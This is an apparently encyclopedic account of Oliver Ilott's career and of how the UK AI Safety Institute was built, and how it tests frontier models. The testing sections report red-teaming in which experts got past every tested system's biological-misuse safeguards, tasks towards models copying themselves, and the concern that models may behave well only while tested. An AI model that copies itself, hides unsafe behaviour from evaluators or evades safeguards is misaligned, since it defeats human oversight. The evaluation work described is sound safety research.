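# Oliver Ilott and the building of the UK AI Safety Institute

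## Ilott's career and the public record of his views

Oliver Ilott, usually called Ollie, is a British civil servant who from 2023 to 2025 ran the first state body built to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 the British government defined them more narrowly, according to the technology news site UKTN (2023), as "highly capable foundation models, which could have dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.) Ilott's organisation began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

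The government itself made the claim to be first, calling the Taskforce "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI" in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) supports the most important part of that claim. It reports that Britain was the first country to get the leading developers to promise officials access to their models before release, and that until then only the companies had been able to do such testing. Ilott is therefore an obvious person to ask whether a government can do this kind of technical work, but he has published very little on AI, and he signed what he did publish as an official.

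### From a think tank to Downing Street

Ilott started out as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how the British state works. His old staff page there, *Oliver Ilott*, describes him as a former senior researcher. It lists a report, *Making policy stick*, on getting government to attend to long-term change, and a number of comment pieces, many about Brexit. He could be blunt in these pieces. When ministers approved the nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, he argued that their value-for-money assessment was not good enough. He also asked whether secrecy or incompetence explained ministers' refusal to disclose who sat on the Brexit cabinet committee, and argued that the public had a right to know the membership of every such committee.

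He joined the civil service in 2017 and worked on Brexit until 2020, according to his official biography, DSIT's *Ollie Ilott*. He then led the strategy team of the Covid taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. He next went to 10 Downing Street as deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister, running the private office's domestic affairs team. A private office is the small group of civil servants who work directly with a minister. They decide which papers reach the minister and in what order, sit in on meetings, record decisions and pass them on to departments. The Prime Minister's private office does this for the whole government, and whoever runs its domestic side sees most of the disputes between departments that the Prime Minister has to settle.

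Sources differ on how large a role Ilott had in these jobs. The AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*, a short speaker biography, describes him as running the Prime Minister's private office, setting up the Covid strategy team and negotiating Brexit. DSIT's description is more modest, and his title supports it, since a deputy principal private secretary ranks below the principal private secretary. The fullest account of his Brexit work is in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, which the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote in September 2023. Hogarth credited Ilott with leading teams "involved in" the negotiations and in passing the legislation, which is a weaker claim than saying he negotiated with the EU himself.

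None of these biographies lists any work on AI before September 2023. They list a series of jobs at the centre of government on urgent and politically exposed problems. Hogarth gave this experience as the reason for hiring Ilott, praising "his ability to recruit and shape best-in-class teams" and his "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He was not a physicist, but he got the physicists the sites, money and staff they needed and kept the rest of the government out of their way. The comparison suggests that Hogarth thought the Taskforce needed someone to do a similar job.

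### How the institute came about

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI developers (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) at Downing Street. TIME reported, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that the conversation began politely with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his guests by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that autumn and got each to agree to give the government access to their latest models before release.

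The agreement had little detail when Sunak announced it at a technology conference in June. The companies had promised "early or priority access", and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. Nobody had settled whether officials would get the models themselves or only a connection to the companies' computers.

A body that could use the access already existed, at least on paper. Sunak had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, with £100 million in funding. In June the government named Hogarth as its chair. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement, promised the team the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind Britain's supply of Covid vaccines. Hogarth liked to call the Taskforce a start-up inside government, but he conceded in his first report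 that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its money, and the Treasury's ordinary spending controls applied. Hogarth said its purpose was to give the public a neutral tester, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, and Hogarth announced Ilott as its director the same day. The first AI Safety Summit followed on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed that powerful AI had the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Taskforce became AISI at the summit, according to the AI Security Institute's biography of Nate Burnikell, an official who served in both. TIME put the new institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time.

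Ilott probably played a limited part in the summit. He arrived eight weeks before it opened, when the date and the hosts' plans were already public. One of Sunak's two personal representatives for the summit, the technology investor Matt Clifford, was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, which tied the two efforts together. The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), from 30 October, has a section on preparing for the summit, so the team that Ilott directed certainly contributed. But his official biographies do not list the summit among his achievements. When the House of Commons took evidence on it a few days after the summit, the witnesses in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) were Clifford and Emran Mian, a more senior DSIT official. The evidence supports saying that Ilott managed the civil servants who got the Taskforce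 ready for Bletchley, but not that he was an architect of the summit.

### Who did what at the top

Three people led the institute in its first two years, and it is easy to credit one of them with another's work. Hogarth, as chair, reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. He came from outside the civil service, wrote the early progress reports in the first person, and spoke for the Taskforce in public. In September 2023, five days after announcing Ilott's appointment, Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

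As director, Ilott was the senior civil servant. Hogarth reported that Ilott was in charge of "the talented civil service team", as distinct from the researchers the Taskforce was then recruiting from universities and AI companies.

Jade Leung joined the top team later, as chief technology officer. The institute's *Fourth progress report* announced her appointment shortly before the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The government has since credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research and its programme of work. So when Ilott and Leung both sign a text about testing methods, as they did the main one, there is good reason to suspect that much of the technical substance comes from Leung or from scientists such as Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist. This is a guess from job titles, as neither Ilott nor Leung has said who wrote which part.

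Ilott stepped down as director in 2025 and that August was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, a rank just below the permanent secretary, the official who heads a department. His new responsibilities covered both "AI opportunities" and AISI itself. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, succeeded him as interim director. The AI policy publication Transformer revealed the appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* and read the choice as a sign of a firmer turn towards national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser on AI, took over as director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) noted that de Zoete had played a key role in setting up the institute. In September 2026 the Cabinet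 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up the post of chief technology officer at the end of the month and stay on as vice-chair.

By June 2026 Ilott's brief had grown beyond AI. London Tech Week's speaker page, *Ollie Ilot* [sic], gave his title as interim director general for emerging technology and AI. It listed his responsibilities as policy on online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology, robotics and AI adoption, and oversight of the institute.

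That summer a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for AI to the centre of government. On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's latest known appointment, to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

The 2023 Taskforce existed to evaluate risk, whereas the new one is meant to direct the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically, so Ilott is presumably its senior official. AISI has moved into the same office, but the announcement does not make it part of the Taskforce, so it is unclear whether Ilott still oversees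 the institute he founded.

### What he has put on record

Ilott published both before and after he joined the civil service. Before joining, he wrote the comment pieces and two Institute for Government reports, *Making policy stick* in 2016 and another in 2017. Both reports bear on how a state builds the expertise it lacks. This earlier writing is about government and does not cover frontier AI, but he wrote it as an outsider who was free to tell ministers that they were wrong.

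The only substantial later text on AI in Ilott's public record is *Our First Year*, an essay he and Leung published in November 2024 to mark the institute's first anniversary. It makes the case for measuring the dangers of AI models by experiment, and describes the institute's tests, its work with other governments and its support for outside research. The essay uses "we" throughout to mean the institute, and some of its language is older. For example, "cutting-edge start-up in government" is very nearly Hogarth's phrase from the year before. Particular phrases in the essay may therefore not be Ilott's own.

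The listings for Ilott's talks give their subjects but do not record his remarks. WIG, a membership body that brings officials and business together, listed him for a members' briefing on 29 April 2026 about progress on the government's AI Opportunities plan. London Tech Week listed him on its Founders Stage on 8 June 2026 for a session called "The Next Wave of AI: Building, Scaling and Winning from the UK". Both subjects are economic, which fits the job he then held. He did not give evidence at the two parliamentary hearings of autumn 2023, where Hogarth, Clifford and Mian spoke. TIME's long profile of the institute quotes Hogarth, Leung and Irving at first hand, but Ilott appears only through a sentence from the anniversary essay, with his name misspelled.

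Some of this reticence comes with the job. British civil servants serve whichever government is in office. In public they speak for their ministers, who answer to Parliament for the government's actions. Hogarth's report noted that DSIT's ministers were accountable for the Taskforce, despite its start-up style. Ilott has now worked on AI under Conservative and Labour Prime Ministers, and he could not have done so if he had aired his own policy opinions in public appearances.

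This affects how much we can learn about his views from the anniversary essay. Ilott and Leung call it "a critical step" to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would set out its existence and powers. Ilott may have believed this, but ministers had already announced the plan and a serving director could hardly have called it a mistake, so the statement is weak evidence of what he thought. Ilott and Leung also admit that there was "no playbook" for such an institute, that evaluation is still a new science, and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. These admissions seem to me better evidence. Caution about liability might explain the last one, but no minister needed the institute to publicise the limits of its methods, and its two most senior staff chose to do so in a piece written to celebrate those methods.

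## How to build expertise inside government

In December 2016, nearly seven years before he took over the Taskforce, Ilott published *Making policy stick* with Randall and two other colleagues. The study, with Ilott as first author, was about the kind of unit he would later run and how a government can keep working on a hard problem after ministers have turned to something else.

They compared four policies that had lasted: British climate policy from 2006, British aid policy from 1997, Ireland's anti-poverty strategy of 1997 to 2007, and policy on rough sleeping (people sleeping on the streets) in England from 1990. They interviewed 20 people, including ministers, senior civil servants and people from business and charities, and held two roundtables. They chose only policies that had some success, so we can learn from their study what those policies have in common, but we can't tell whether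 failed policies had the same features. Two of the four faltered later, and these are the most informative because we can see what had changed by then.

According to the report, a long-term policy goes through three phases. In the first, "rising salience", an issue climbs the political agenda and ministers have to say what the problem is and what solving it would look like. Precise targets can wait, because they tend to be arbitrary at this stage. In the second, "building blocks", ministers and officials set up the institutions, targets and policies. In the third, "embedding", ministers lose interest and those arrangements have to work without them. Most of the report's advice is based on the expectation that political support will run out.

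A special unit belongs to the building-blocks phase. It is a small, ring-fenced group of civil servants with a prominent leader and the backing of the centre of government. It is meant to turn a prime minister's interest into a new way of handling a problem that Whitehall (the central government departments) has failed to solve. Ilott and colleagues thought such a unit needed an unusual official, someone disruptive who also knew how to work within the system. This official has little formal power over other departments, which cooperate because they believe the prime minister is behind the unit. They quoted a line from the Institute for Government's earlier research on special units: "You have to magic the power and now say you've got it." Ministers therefore have to give the leader political cover, or a "licence to operate", and a good leader will make the most of it.

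Because a special unit relies on borrowed power, the authors expected it to last a few years at most and to lose its effectiveness as soon as central support waned. They advised planning for the unit's replacement while designing it. An ordinary department should then take over the work, provided it has enough political weight and puts a senior enough official in charge.

They also doubted that a government could protect a policy by binding its successors. A new government with a strong mandate can repeal a law, or keep it and ignore its spirit. They preferred to seek agreement between the parties on the nature of the problem, but allowed that the right law can help. The Climate Change Act obliges ministers to set a new carbon budget every five years, so they have to return to the subject.

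### The Rough Sleepers Unit

The rough sleeping case, one of the four, shows both what a special unit can do and what can go wrong when it closes. In 1990 the Conservative government responded to a visible rise in rough sleeping with £96 million over three years for hostels, housing and outreach in London. It did not know how many people were sleeping rough outside London, so in 1996 it worked with charities on a method for counting them. Labour took office the next year and inherited a baseline that was hard to dispute. In 1998 its new Social Exclusion Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, set a target of cutting rough sleeping by two-thirds by 2002.

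The government created the Rough Sleepers Unit in April 1999 to meet that target. It chose Louise Casey, deputy director of the homelessness charity Shelter, to run the unit, and many of the staff came from outside the civil service. The unit sat inside the environment and transport department but reported directly to the permanent secretary and answered to Number 10 for its results. It paid for hostel beds, hired specialists in addiction and mental health, and worked on prevention with people leaving care, prison and the armed forces. It met the target in 2001, a year early. The official count fell from 1,850 in 1998 to 585 in 2002.

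In 2002 ministers merged the unit into a new Homelessness Directorate. The people Ilott and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this was a mistake. Most thought the government began to lose focus then. Nobody set a new target, the department that took over had little influence, and Gordon Brown, who succeeded Tony Blair in 2007, had a different view of poverty. Others said that the count stayed at around 500 until 2009, that homelessness law had improved, and that many of the unit's staff were still in post years later.

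The paper took a position in between. It accepted that closing the unit seemed sensible, but argued that the weak department and the missing target had made it easier for numbers to rise again. They rose from 1,768 in 2010 to 3,569 in 2015, on a revised method of counting. Austerity and welfare reform presumably explain a good part of this, so it is hard to say how much a better handover would have achieved.

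### The trade report

Ilott's next report was about a lack of expertise in trade. Britain had decided to leave the European Union, which had negotiated trade agreements on its behalf. *Taking back control of trade policy* (2017), which Ilott wrote with Ines Stelk and Jill Rutter, argued that ministers and the civil service were nowhere near ready to negotiate their own. British officials tend to move from one subject to another, so the report recommended that trade officials spend their careers on trade. Dunton (2017), in *Department for International Trade ‘risks overstretching itself’*, described the proposal as a trade profession with its own graduate entry, modelled on the aid department, where turnover among graduate entrants was below 5%.

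The harshest criticism came from Rutter, who ran the Institute for Government's Brexit programme. Rutter called Whitehall's standard ways of working "generalist, secretive and unwilling to make difficult trade-offs", and said these were all obstacles to good trade policy. Ilott warned against wasting the government's limited capacity. In *Post-Brexit trade strategy*, Ilott (2017) estimated from other countries' experience that the new trade department could run three to five negotiations at once and would stall if it tried more. (The report itself, as Dunton quoted it, put the figure at four to five.) He advised starting with the agreements the EU already had, then gaining experience with smaller partners such as Australia and New Zealand before trying China or India.

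The trade department replied that it had more than 3,000 people and that its trade policy group had quadrupled since the previous summer. This was a poor answer because the criticism was not about staff numbers. Hogarth later had the same difficulty showing what the Taskforce could do.

### The Taskforce as a special unit

Ilott does not appear to have publicly linked either report to AISI. The connection between his earlier theory and the institute is this reference's interpretation, but the resemblance is close.

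The Taskforce had one policy problem to work on, the Prime Minister's personal interest, and permission to work differently. Like the Rough Sleepers Unit, it sat inside a department, in its case DSIT, which had about 1,500 civil servants. It had to follow the department's rules on money and conflicts of interest, but Hogarth could bypass the department by going directly to the Prime Minister.

The Taskforce's leadership differed from that of the Rough Sleepers Unit, where Casey had been the outside expert, the public face and the manager. The Taskforce split the job between Hogarth, the outsider, and Ilott, the insider, which helps to explain the "General Groves" remark. In the same report, the Frontier AI Taskforce's first, Hogarth joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service". He needed a director who already knew which approvals a new team required and whom to call when one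 got stuck. The comparison with Groves is flattering but limited, because Groves had wartime priority for money and materials, while Ilott worked under the normal Treasury controls.

Ilott was also the sort of generalist that Rutter had complained about. The Taskforce made up for this by surrounding him with specialists, many of whom worked elsewhere. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the director of GCHQ. The Taskforce also brought in partner organisations, such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves and act on their own, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. It had 11 partners by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024.

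Ilott and colleagues had recommended much the same in 2016, arguing that a government new to a problem should borrow analysis from outside, as ministers had done with the count of rough sleepers. For frontier AI, however, there were few outsiders to borrow from, and they were close to the companies. ARC Evals, for example, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Recruiting on a government salary

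In his first report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on AI: "there's no one in the government who could get it right". This was nearly true in June 2023, when DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience. The team then grew quickly.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
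|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 |
| October 2023 | – | 150 |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – |
| Mid-2026 | over 100 | – |

The figures up to May 2024 come from Hogarth's four progress reports, which he modelled on the updates that start-ups send to investors. The last figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website and covers all technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives roughly 100 employees in total, though this is probably the technical staff alone. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026) gives about 100 technical experts and about 200 staff in total. It is a weaker source because it is an automated summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving.

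Hogarth called recruitment the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report. Even so, the AI Security Institute told applicants in early 2026 that most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000. An advert from 2025, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, offered the top figure by adding a technical talent allowance of £76,230 to a base salary of £68,770. The post sat outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government, and pay is one of the few areas where we can see what that means in practice, because the institute has an exemption that most of the civil service lacks.

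Even £145,000 is little compared with what the AI companies pay. The Star reported that many of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some of them called a "tour of duty" in government. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, also gave up a good deal when he sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

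Some evidence suggests that the mission attracts people. One senior recruit, writing on the AI Security Institute's blog, worried that safety research was progressing too slowly and that market forces pushed AI companies to put speed before caution. A higher salary at one of those companies would not have addressed either worry. But this recruit accepted the job, and the blog doesn't include accounts from people who chose higher pay instead.

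Other civil service rules still apply. The AI Security Institute's 2025 job advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, promised recruitment on merit through fair and open competition. Candidates also needed security clearance, which requires at least two years' residence in Britain, and had to be willing to undergo further, more intrusive vetting. The residence requirement must rule out some of the best candidates, because so many frontier researchers live in California.

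There is little evidence on turnover beyond individual cases. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that David Krueger was returning to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had named as a research director the previous October, was also moving to a looser arrangement. Neither case suggests a crisis, since Krueger had joined to help in the run-up to the summit and Chowdhury had other projects.

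In 2017 Ilott wanted trade specialists who would stay for a whole career, but AISI's tours of duty bring in specialists who may leave after a few years. There is a case for this in AI, where knowledge dates quickly and someone fresh from a leading company may know things that a ten-year veteran of Whitehall does not. But it means the institute has to keep recruiting replacements in competition with employers who get richer every year.

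### What the numbers measure

Hogarth described years of experience as the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. This was reasonable to track in the summer of 2023, when the team had produced nothing else to count and could do nothing without researchers. But it is a poor measure of state capacity. One person with 20 years' experience counts the same as ten people with two years each, and Hogarth's reports do not define "frontier" experience. More importantly, a government's ability to do a task also depends on its tools and authority. Experienced researchers are of limited use if they lack computing power, if companies won't let them see the models, or if nobody acts on what they find.

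The Rough Sleepers Unit's success was much easier to measure than AISI's. Its target was to reduce the number of people sleeping on the streets, and anyone could check whether that number had fallen. AISI can't have such a clear measure because its purpose is to help prevent disasters, and disasters that have not happened can't be counted.

The institute responds by pointing to its work. By May 2024, Hogarth had dropped the years of experience from his progress report. The headings in that report, the institute's fourth, read "First, we built state capacity… and now we ship," and he listed three products: a round of tests on publicly available models, free software for running such tests, and an international survey of the science of AI risk. In its review of 2025, the institute made the same case by citing its first report on trends in frontier AI, which drew on two years of testing.

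Better evidence comes from April 2026, when Anthropic judged a new model, Mythos, too dangerous to release to the public because it was so effective at finding security flaws. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A department with a single researcher could not have tested the model and published results that quickly.

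The hiring gave the British state an ability it had lacked. But TIME concluded in January 2025 that AISI had yet to prove that its testing could make AI systems safer, and experienced staff alone cannot settle that question. The Star noted that the institute has no regulatory power. Insiders told TIME that governments need this sort of expertise to have any say over the technology. They are probably right, but a government could have plenty of expertise and still be ignored.

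### Surviving a change of prime minister

In 2016, Ilott and colleagues quoted an earlier finding that the leaders of special units are "done for" once they lose the prime minister's interest. On that theory, AISI should have been in trouble by now, because Rishi Sunak, who created the Taskforce, lost office in the summer of 2024 and his successor, Keir Starmer, has also left office.

The institute has outlasted both of them and DSIT. In October 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced an additional £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a large sum for a body that had been receiving £66 million a year. When the Cabinet Office announced in September that Leung would become vice-chair, it also made her security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, which Ilott now leads. Number 10 still takes an interest in the institute. On 30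 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026).

Part of the explanation may be that Sunak did what the 2016 report advised, whether or not anyone had it in mind. He replaced the Taskforce with a longer-term institute within months, while he still had the power to do so. The parties also had some agreement on AI. Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful AI developers, so it had no reason to close the body that tested their models.

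But AISI's survival is weak evidence that it could manage without a prime minister's favour, because it has not yet had to. The theory is about what happens when political interest fades, but interest in the dangers of AI has grown. Hürriyet Daily News attributed the latest increase to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

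In the 2016 report's terms, AISI is still in the building-blocks phase. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert, advertised "direct lines to No. 10". Those lines are very useful while the prime minister cares about AI risk. Ilott and colleagues would have told the institute to prepare for one who doesn't, mainly by building agreement between the political parties. They were less confident in legislation, although Ilott later publicly supported putting AISI on a statutory footing.

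## How the institute tests AI models

In their anniversary essay, Ilott and Leung argue that people who fear a danger from AI should measure it. They respond "then let's measure that risk" to three fears: that attackers will use powerful models to break into computers, that models will resist human control, and that someone will use them to manipulate the public.

This claim doesn't assume that the dangers are real, so a sceptic can accept it as easily as someone who fears them. But it applies only to fears that researchers can test by experiment. They can fairly easily test whether a model can break into a computer by setting one up and letting the model try. Testing whether a model would resist human control is much harder, since it might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

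*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, is the fullest early account of the institute's methods. In it, the institute concedes that it can't assess risk from test results without first working out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

AISI's tests cover five areas: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents (models that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one), safeguards, and effects on society. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by AISI, gives an example of the last. Researchers asked a model for career advice for an invented teenager who liked French and history. When they said the teenager's parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When they said the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of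 the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian instead.

### Getting access to the models

In the summer of 2023, British officials asked the AI companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to TIME, the companies considered this out of the question. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and a company that handed them to one government would find it harder to refuse others. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it.

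The models therefore stayed on the companies' own computers, which meant that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour from them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to put no classified information into the models.

This meant asking models about harmless stand-ins for dangerous things. Irving, the chief scientist, told TIME that if a model can give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus, "it can do the same thing for the dangerous virus". This is probably true of general laboratory skill, but less obviously true where the dangerous case requires knowledge that the harmless one doesn't. AISI accepts that it has to check its stand-ins with experts.

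The institute also wanted more access to models than a chat window provides. In October 2024 it said that good testing required a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. More than a year later, it reported that it often still couldn't do further training. The companies grant all this access voluntarily, so the institute can request more but can't require it.

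### Three kinds of test

AISI has little time to test a model before a company releases it, so it designs and approves its experiments, and even drafts the report, before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation of the results afterwards. Testing starts with quick automated checks. If the results are worrying or surprising, AISI follows up with slower work that can take several weeks.

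The quick checks are mostly question sets. Software puts hundreds of questions to a model, and another model grades the answers against a marking guide that experts wrote. This takes few resources, so the institute can repeat it on every new model to see how fast abilities are growing. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, for example, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

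In a 2024 check, the automated grader almost never passed an answer that human experts had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On those, its agreement with the experts was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.8. The larger problem is that the tests measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it helps someone do something. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

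Some automated tests give the model a task. In a common cyber-security format, testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, somewhere in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, its own testing software, which can hold a conversation with a model, let it use tools and grade the result. The institute made Inspect freely available in spring 2024, and Ilott and Leung marked the anniversary by adding dozens of ready-made tests. They reported that other governments and some leading developers were already using the software. Anyone can run these public tests to see whether the results match, but outsiders can't do this with the institute's private tests.

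In expert red-teaming, specialists in a threat spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Their successes are convincing because they show exactly what help the model gave. But the institute usually tries each scenario only once, so a failure proves little, and an expert's success doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

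Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Of the three methods, only this one directly measures whether the model makes a difference, which matters because a model that repeats what anyone could find online adds no danger. But these studies are slow and expensive, the tasks have to be harmless, and the volunteers are not criminals.

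They also need a lot of volunteers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 novices attempt a task using only the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 have a model as well, and 32 succeed. The gain is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be luck. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error of the difference:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points

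A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from about 0 to 24 points. The model might make no difference, or it might more than double the success rate, from 20% to 44%. The study doesn't settle whether the model helps, and it would be a mistake to report it as evidence that the model is harmless. Four times as many volunteers, 400 in each group, would settle the question if the success rates stayed the same, because the interval would shrink to about 6 to 18 points.

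One of the institute's real studies gave a much clearer answer. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts who used frontier models were better at writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus than people who had only the internet. Their odds of success were 4.7 times as high, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. (In the invented example the odds were only 1.9 times as high.)

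This is strong evidence that the models helped, but odds can make a gain sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model. Writing a workable plan is also easier than carrying it out.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

AISI published its first detailed results in May 2024, while Ilott was director. It had tested five models already in public use, which it identified only by colour. On more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, most of the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training, who had web access and up to an hour per question.

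The models were much weaker at carrying out tasks. The best ones solved more than half of 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students but struggled with puzzles for university students. The two best agents completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the long ones. Safeguards were poor. All four models tested for this complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

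By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models. TIME found that the institute had tested at least three of them before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test said it had revealed no significant new risks. Joint tests with the American institute showed that a version of Claude was better than any other model the two institutes had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research.

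The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems and draws on two years of testing. It appeared after Ilott had stepped down, but most of the testing took place while he was director.

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level (one to three years' experience) | under 9% (late 2023) | about 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
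| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require at least ten years' experience. In biology, models overtook PhD-level experts in 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher. The experts averaged only 38% on these hard questions, so the top score was about 61%.

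Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. AISI measured how long an expert needed to get past the protections against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes and the other took more than seven hours. Even so, the testers eventually got past the protections of every system they tried. More capable models were not noticeably better protected, which suggests that safeguards depend on how much effort a company puts into them.

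The findings on society were more reassuring. Researchers found that people who used a chatbot to look into political issues learned almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet themselves. But the institute also found that larger models were more persuasive, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

### Results from 2026

All of the 2026 results came after Ilott's directorship, although he still oversaw the institute from DSIT for part of the year. They show models' cyber abilities growing faster than AISI had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. Task length would nearly triple in a year at the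 older rate and grow almost sixfold at the newer one.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

The institute has also had to make its cyber ranges harder as models have improved. These are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In December 2025 the institute reported that models still struggled with the early stages of one range. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-security agency.

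The hardest test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

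Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence of a large jump in ability, though it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

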